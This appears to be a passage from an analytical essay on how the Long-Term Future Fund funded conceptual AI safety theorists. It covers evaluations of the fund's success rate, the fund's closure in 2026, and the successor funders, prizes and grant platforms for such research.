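| Met or beat expectations, out of the 17 | 65% | 63% |

Grants that went as well as expected should probably count as successes, which gives a success rate of 48% if the six unclear grants are treated as failures and 65% if they are left out. If all six went well, the rate would be 74%. Sempere's experience is a reason not to assume that the unclear grants failed. He at first took a lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up, he found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

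Sempere published only two of his ratings, and neither was for research. One was for Robert Miles, whose videos about AI safety averaged about 20,000 views before his grant and 107,000 in the two years after it. Sempere rated this grant as more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers went on to do anything. The other was for a community centre in Moscow, which got the middle rating. Its organiser said it had survived and become financially independent. Sempere kept the remaining ratings private because they were speculative and a wrong one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, only a small group can check his judgement.

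### Why this isn't a success rate for theory

At most four of the grants he rated were conceptual, namely Turner's first and the three for deconfusion. The published table doesn't show how he rated any of them, or whether any were among the five he left out. Even all four results would be far too few to estimate a success rate. If two had succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 93%.

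The rating method also suits some projects better than others. It is easy to check whether a workshop took place, and Sempere found that event organisers had generally delivered. Rating Girardo's project in the same way would have meant deciding whether a set of mathematical terms was the right one, which he couldn't have done with a web search. Two years is also a very short time for theoretical work. Wentworth published the telephone theorem almost two years after his first grant, and natural latents took another two years.

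In the discussion of the review, Sempere observed that individual researchers had mostly done well, and that the plans of those who hadn't done well seemed less well defined. If that pattern is real, it would be a concern for conceptual research, where defining the problem is often most of the work. But Sempere noted that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. To rule this out, somebody would have to rate the plans without knowing the results.

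He also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better than the rest. Turner and Wentworth fit this pattern, but the deconfusion researchers, as far as anyone can tell from Zhu's write-ups, did not. The pattern is a good guide for a cautious fund, but following it means applicants must first do similar work unpaid. That shuts out people who can't afford to work unpaid for a year, and they were among those a personal grant would have helped most.

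Counting successes may be the wrong way to judge a fund that practises hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund makes twenty grants of $30,000. If 13 of them produce work worth $40,000 each and the rest produce nothing, the fund has a success rate of 65% but has turned $600,000 into $520,000. If one produces work worth $2 million and the other 19 produce nothing, the success rate is 5% but the fund has more than tripled its money. One reader of the review, unlike Sempere, worried that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The table can't be used to settle this because it has no category for an enormous success. Nearly all the value of the two rounds could have come from a single grant, possibly one that Sempere rated a disappointment.

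### Later evaluations

The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, whatever its conclusions. The next outside assessment came from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and wanted to know which funds it could recommend to its donors. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) named the LTFF as a top-rated fund for reducing global catastrophic risks.

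The recommendation was based on a comparison with the only real alternative, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found no clear reason to prefer either fund, so Giving What We Can recommended both and split the budget of its own fund for such risks equally between them. Longview's fund was meant to back larger projects that a wide range of donors could understand. The LTFF also supported small projects that were hard to understand without knowing the field, including much of the conceptual research it funded. The lack of a clear preference between the funds does not show whether this riskier part of the LTFF's spending was worthwhile.

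Townsend acknowledged that his team had little specialist knowledge of these risks, that experts often disagreed about whether a grant did good or harm, and that few projects had a track record. The team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. The LTFF had made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, so even if the researchers had spent all ten days reading about those grants, they would have had about 18 minutes for each.

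Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a 2026 page for donors about the LTFF's successor, mentions the LTFF only as a predecessor evaluated in 2023. Neither that evaluation nor Sempere's review shows how often the LTFF's grants to theorists succeeded.

Much of the material for a proper count probably exists. Grantees had to report to the fund on how they had spent their money, and Sempere suggested using such reports to make evaluations quicker. Somebody with access to the reports could ask the recipients of the 38 conceptual grants what they had produced and who had used it, then publish the totals without names. If each grant took ten hours, which is how long Habryka thought it took to vet a stranger, the work would take one person about ten weeks full-time. At $100 an hour, it would cost $38,000, or 2% of what the fund spent on the grants.

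## The closing of the fund in 2026 and what replaced it

Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's last lead, announced on 11 August 2026 that the fund was closing. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page (2026) gives the same date and minute for EA Funds' announcement of a successor. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million and a queue of applicants. But its managers had decided to leave, and they thought donors had trusted them in particular to choose the grants, so they closed the fund instead of handing it to a new team.

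### Why the managers left

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh gave his own reasons for the closure and warned that his colleagues might disagree with some of them. He thought the fund had become less necessary. Few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical safety, policy, career changes and recruiting people to the field. Others were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh didn't list conceptual research among the well-served areas, though some of it would count as technical safety.

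He and the other managers also had work they thought was more valuable than making grants. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders can share applications and split the cost of grants.

Parikh thought failing to notice important, underrated ideas was a bigger obstacle to spending the new money well than a lack of hours for reading applications. In his experience, full-time grantmakers rarely knew any area deeply enough to back a promising but low-status idea. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) put more weight on the number of grantmakers. He estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and that the total would soon pass $1 billion.

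A lone theorist could suffer from a shortage of either expertise or time among grantmakers. More hours from someone who doesn't know learning theory would not have helped the LTFF much in judging Vanessa Kosoy's work. But if 60 grantmakers had to give away $1 billion a year in grants of $50,000, each would have to make more than 330 grants a year, which is more than the whole LTFF made in the year to March 2023. The obvious solution is to make bigger grants, but a person working alone can't use them.

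Parikh's last reason was that many of the grants he was most excited about, such as grants to individuals, created unusual legal or reputational risks for CEA, the charity that housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only what CEA could handle. He thought this was a reasonable choice for CEA but didn't want to keep working that way. Independent researchers were therefore harder to fund for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. The new fund can still make such grants, and Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were trying to make the process easier.

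### Whose track record it was

Parikh wanted the successor to have a different name because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team using the old name would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* takes the same view. The organisation's researchers decided that they couldn't apply their 2023 evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund, which they plan to evaluate in early 2027.

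If Parikh is right, somebody who copied the LTFF's application form and voting scale would get little of what made it work. They would need people with similar judgement, and it is hard to tell from the public record who had it. The fund never published how each manager voted, and the managers made no formal forecasts. Alex Zhu and Evan Hubinger, who wrote the cases for funding several of its theorists, had left years before it closed. An imitator could avoid this problem with fairly little effort by recording every manager's scores and reasons at the time, then checking five years later whose favourites had done well.

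### The last $3.7 million

The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the balance, or $2.8 million. They planned to spend it on people who had already applied and on projects in the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka expected the LTFF to put about $2 million into that round. The remaining $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund, so that it could make grants before raising its own money. Conceptual research received 6.4% of the funding in the LTFF's last itemised report. The same share of the $2.8 million would be about $180,000, slightly less than John Wentworth's grant in January 2024.

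Habryka was both a manager of the LTFF and the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the new platform. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's contribution. These would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter on the announcement approved but thought the more important conflict of interest was in choosing who would receive the grants. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

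### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a system built on software that had already distributed more than $100 million, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each evaluator submits an order of priority for funding, such as $60,000 for one project, then money for a second once another dollar would do more good there. Funders can follow one evaluator, divide their money among several, or choose projects themselves. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

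Suppose one funder is giving away $8 million and another $2 million, and both want a theorist to have at least $50,000. The first pays $40,000 and the second $10,000. If the second funder wants the theorist to have $100,000, it pays the other $50,000 alone.

No evaluator or funder on the Commons can block a grant that another wants to make. A single supporter can get a project funded if a funder trusts them enough, whereas at the LTFF one manager who expected harm could block a project that several colleagues liked. This makes it easier to fund unpopular theories but also harmful work, though the risk of harm is fairly small for abstract mathematics.

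The theorist still needs an evaluator who will read the application. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the platform's first round, welcomed it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He had just helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund judge more than 200 applications, a job meant to take 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, and he thought the process was breaking down. On the Commons, he planned to skip applications outside his main interests by default. That should improve his judgements, but if every evaluator does the same, a proposal in agent foundations might get no serious reading. The LTFF, by contrast, assigned a manager to every application that passed its first check.

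How evaluators are paid could make this worse. They receive 2% of what funders allocate through them, so an evaluator with $2 million to direct earns $40,000, whatever the size of the grants. If each grant takes ten hours to check, the evaluator would earn $100 an hour on forty grants of $50,000 and $1,000 an hour on four grants of $500,000. Small grants to strangers depend on evaluators caring more about doing good than about their hourly rate, which they may well do.

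Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. The Commons can act as fiscal sponsor for individuals doing charitable work, receiving donations and passing them on. Some of its funders can pay for work that isn't legally charitable, so a case like Wentworth's in 2021, when the LTFF had to refer him to a private funder, would be simpler to handle. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see an application, so applicants don't have to write to each one but have less privacy. The Commons probably can't send money to people in Russia or India.

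Before the Commons' first round, its organisers expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million. The Commons has since decided the grants, and Mowshowitz expected a second round to finish in January 2027. If conceptual research got 6.4% of one such round, it would receive $1 million to $1.6 million, compared with $1.9 million over five years in the LTFF's reports. Funders set their own priorities, so they may give it a different share. Funders and evaluators also decide whether to publish their choices, so these grants may be harder to count than the LTFF's.

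### A fund for new organisations

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. Parikh advises the fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply at any time, and typical grants are between $10,000 and $150,000. Only two of the LTFF's 38 conceptual grants, both to Wentworth, exceeded that range.

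The case for the fund is mostly about organisations. In its launch announcement, EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, a writer on philanthropy, that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Ransohoff argues that giving will then be limited by the number of good places to send the money, and that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough exist in time. EA Funds concludes that somebody should pay for many small experiments now, accept that most will fail, and let larger funders take over funding the successes.

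Funding a lone theorist does almost nothing to solve that problem. At Wentworth's 2024 rate of $200,000 a year, $37 billion would pay 185,000 theorists for a year. The deadline is also too soon, since it falls in February 2028, eighteen months after the launch, and Wentworth's main results took longer than that. A theorist who applied in 2026 might have only a few forum posts to show by then.

None of this rules out a first grant. EA Funds wants to stay open-ended and expects some of its best grants to be ones it wouldn't have thought to ask for. Later grants may be harder to get, because a theorist in the sixth year of a project is no longer at an early stage and may have no larger funder to move on to. Forming a small organisation could help, as Kosoy has done with CORAL. Funding CORAL to hire its third researcher is closer to the kind of grant the fund describes than paying another year's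 stipend would be.

EA Funds also disagrees with Parikh about what kind of person should choose grants. It credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a leader who went full-time and hired a strong team. The announcement's evidence for that success is an ambitious strategy and a lot of money raised, neither of which shows that the grants got better. A full-time team can probably answer applicants faster, which matters to someone choosing between a grant and a job. But it would still have to rely on referees for a proposal like Kosoy's, as the LTFF did.

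### Other places to apply

Some of the new money is meant for work similar to that of the LTFF's theorists. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Max Harms announced awards for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The largest, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a way to construct goals that accept changes. Harms deliberately passed over Wentworth and several other well-known researchers in favour of less established ones. He also planned to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons.

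Prizes spare a funder from predicting which ideas will work, which was the hardest part of the LTFF's job. But prizes pay only after the research is done, so they mainly help people with savings or another income.

Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a round open to individuals without a legal entity, including for exploratory work if their past achievements justify it. One reviewer, Gavin Leech, was looking for "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. Governments also fund theory now. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, included mathematics and learning theory in the first round of its Alignment Project.

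| Source | Money | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | $15 million to $25 million expected in the first round | Anyone whom a participating funder or evaluator chooses |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 each | Individuals and new or existing organisations with early-stage projects |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | $75,000 in two rounds of prizes in 2026, with over $60,000 more planned for December | About two dozen researchers so far |
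| grantmaking.ai | $1 million, at $5,000 to $50,000 each | Individuals and organisations working on existential risks from AI |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Varies by project | 60 projects, from more than 800 applications |

The first two rounds of corrigibility prizes average about $3,000 per researcher, which wouldn't support anyone for long. The Alignment Project accepted at most 7.5% of its applications, while the LTFF accepted about 16% in 2020. The Alignment Project's applicants came from 466 institutions, and it asked the 101 on its shortlist for detailed plans and budgets. This process suits Kosoy, who has a university post, better than someone working alone who can't yet say what the right definitions are.

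### Who is better off

Someone with the record Wentworth had in 2019 would probably find funding more easily in 2026. Wentworth had public posts that people could judge and researchers who would vouch for him, and on the Commons a similar applicant would need to convince only one evaluator with enough funding. At least one grantmaker is looking for such people. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a search for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems.

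The outlook is worse for theorists whom no evaluator knows. Mowshowitz expects new donors, left to themselves, to prefer safe choices that are easy to understand and to miss projects that are small or strange. He hopes the Commons will correct this, but it is too new to have shown that it can. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field, is looking for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind* (2026), which doesn't obviously suit someone who wants to spend three years on the definition of a goal.

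Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding still discourage ambitious safety research, and thanked people who had taken such risks and failed. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, asked which research Braun meant. He was glad that people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but thought that work on understanding the inside of neural networks had probably harmed the field by drawing researchers away from better work. So even people who agree that the incentives are biased may not want more money for any particular theorist.

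*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written while the fund was still open, predicted that nothing would fully replace it soon, because proposed alternatives tended to fail quickly or do less than planned. The Commons and the Transformative AI Fund together cover most of what the LTFF did, and the Commons has far more money. Neither has yet had to decide whether to renew funding for a theorist who has worked for four years without a practical result.

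Both also depend on the AI industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the Commons' main funders, had much of their wealth tied to AI. Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less then.

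That is plausible for urgent work but probably wrong for theory. A crash would probably slow progress towards self-improving AI, which would make theorists' slow research more valuable just when they could lose their funding. A stipend paid several years in advance would protect them, though the LTFF usually paid in much shorter stages.
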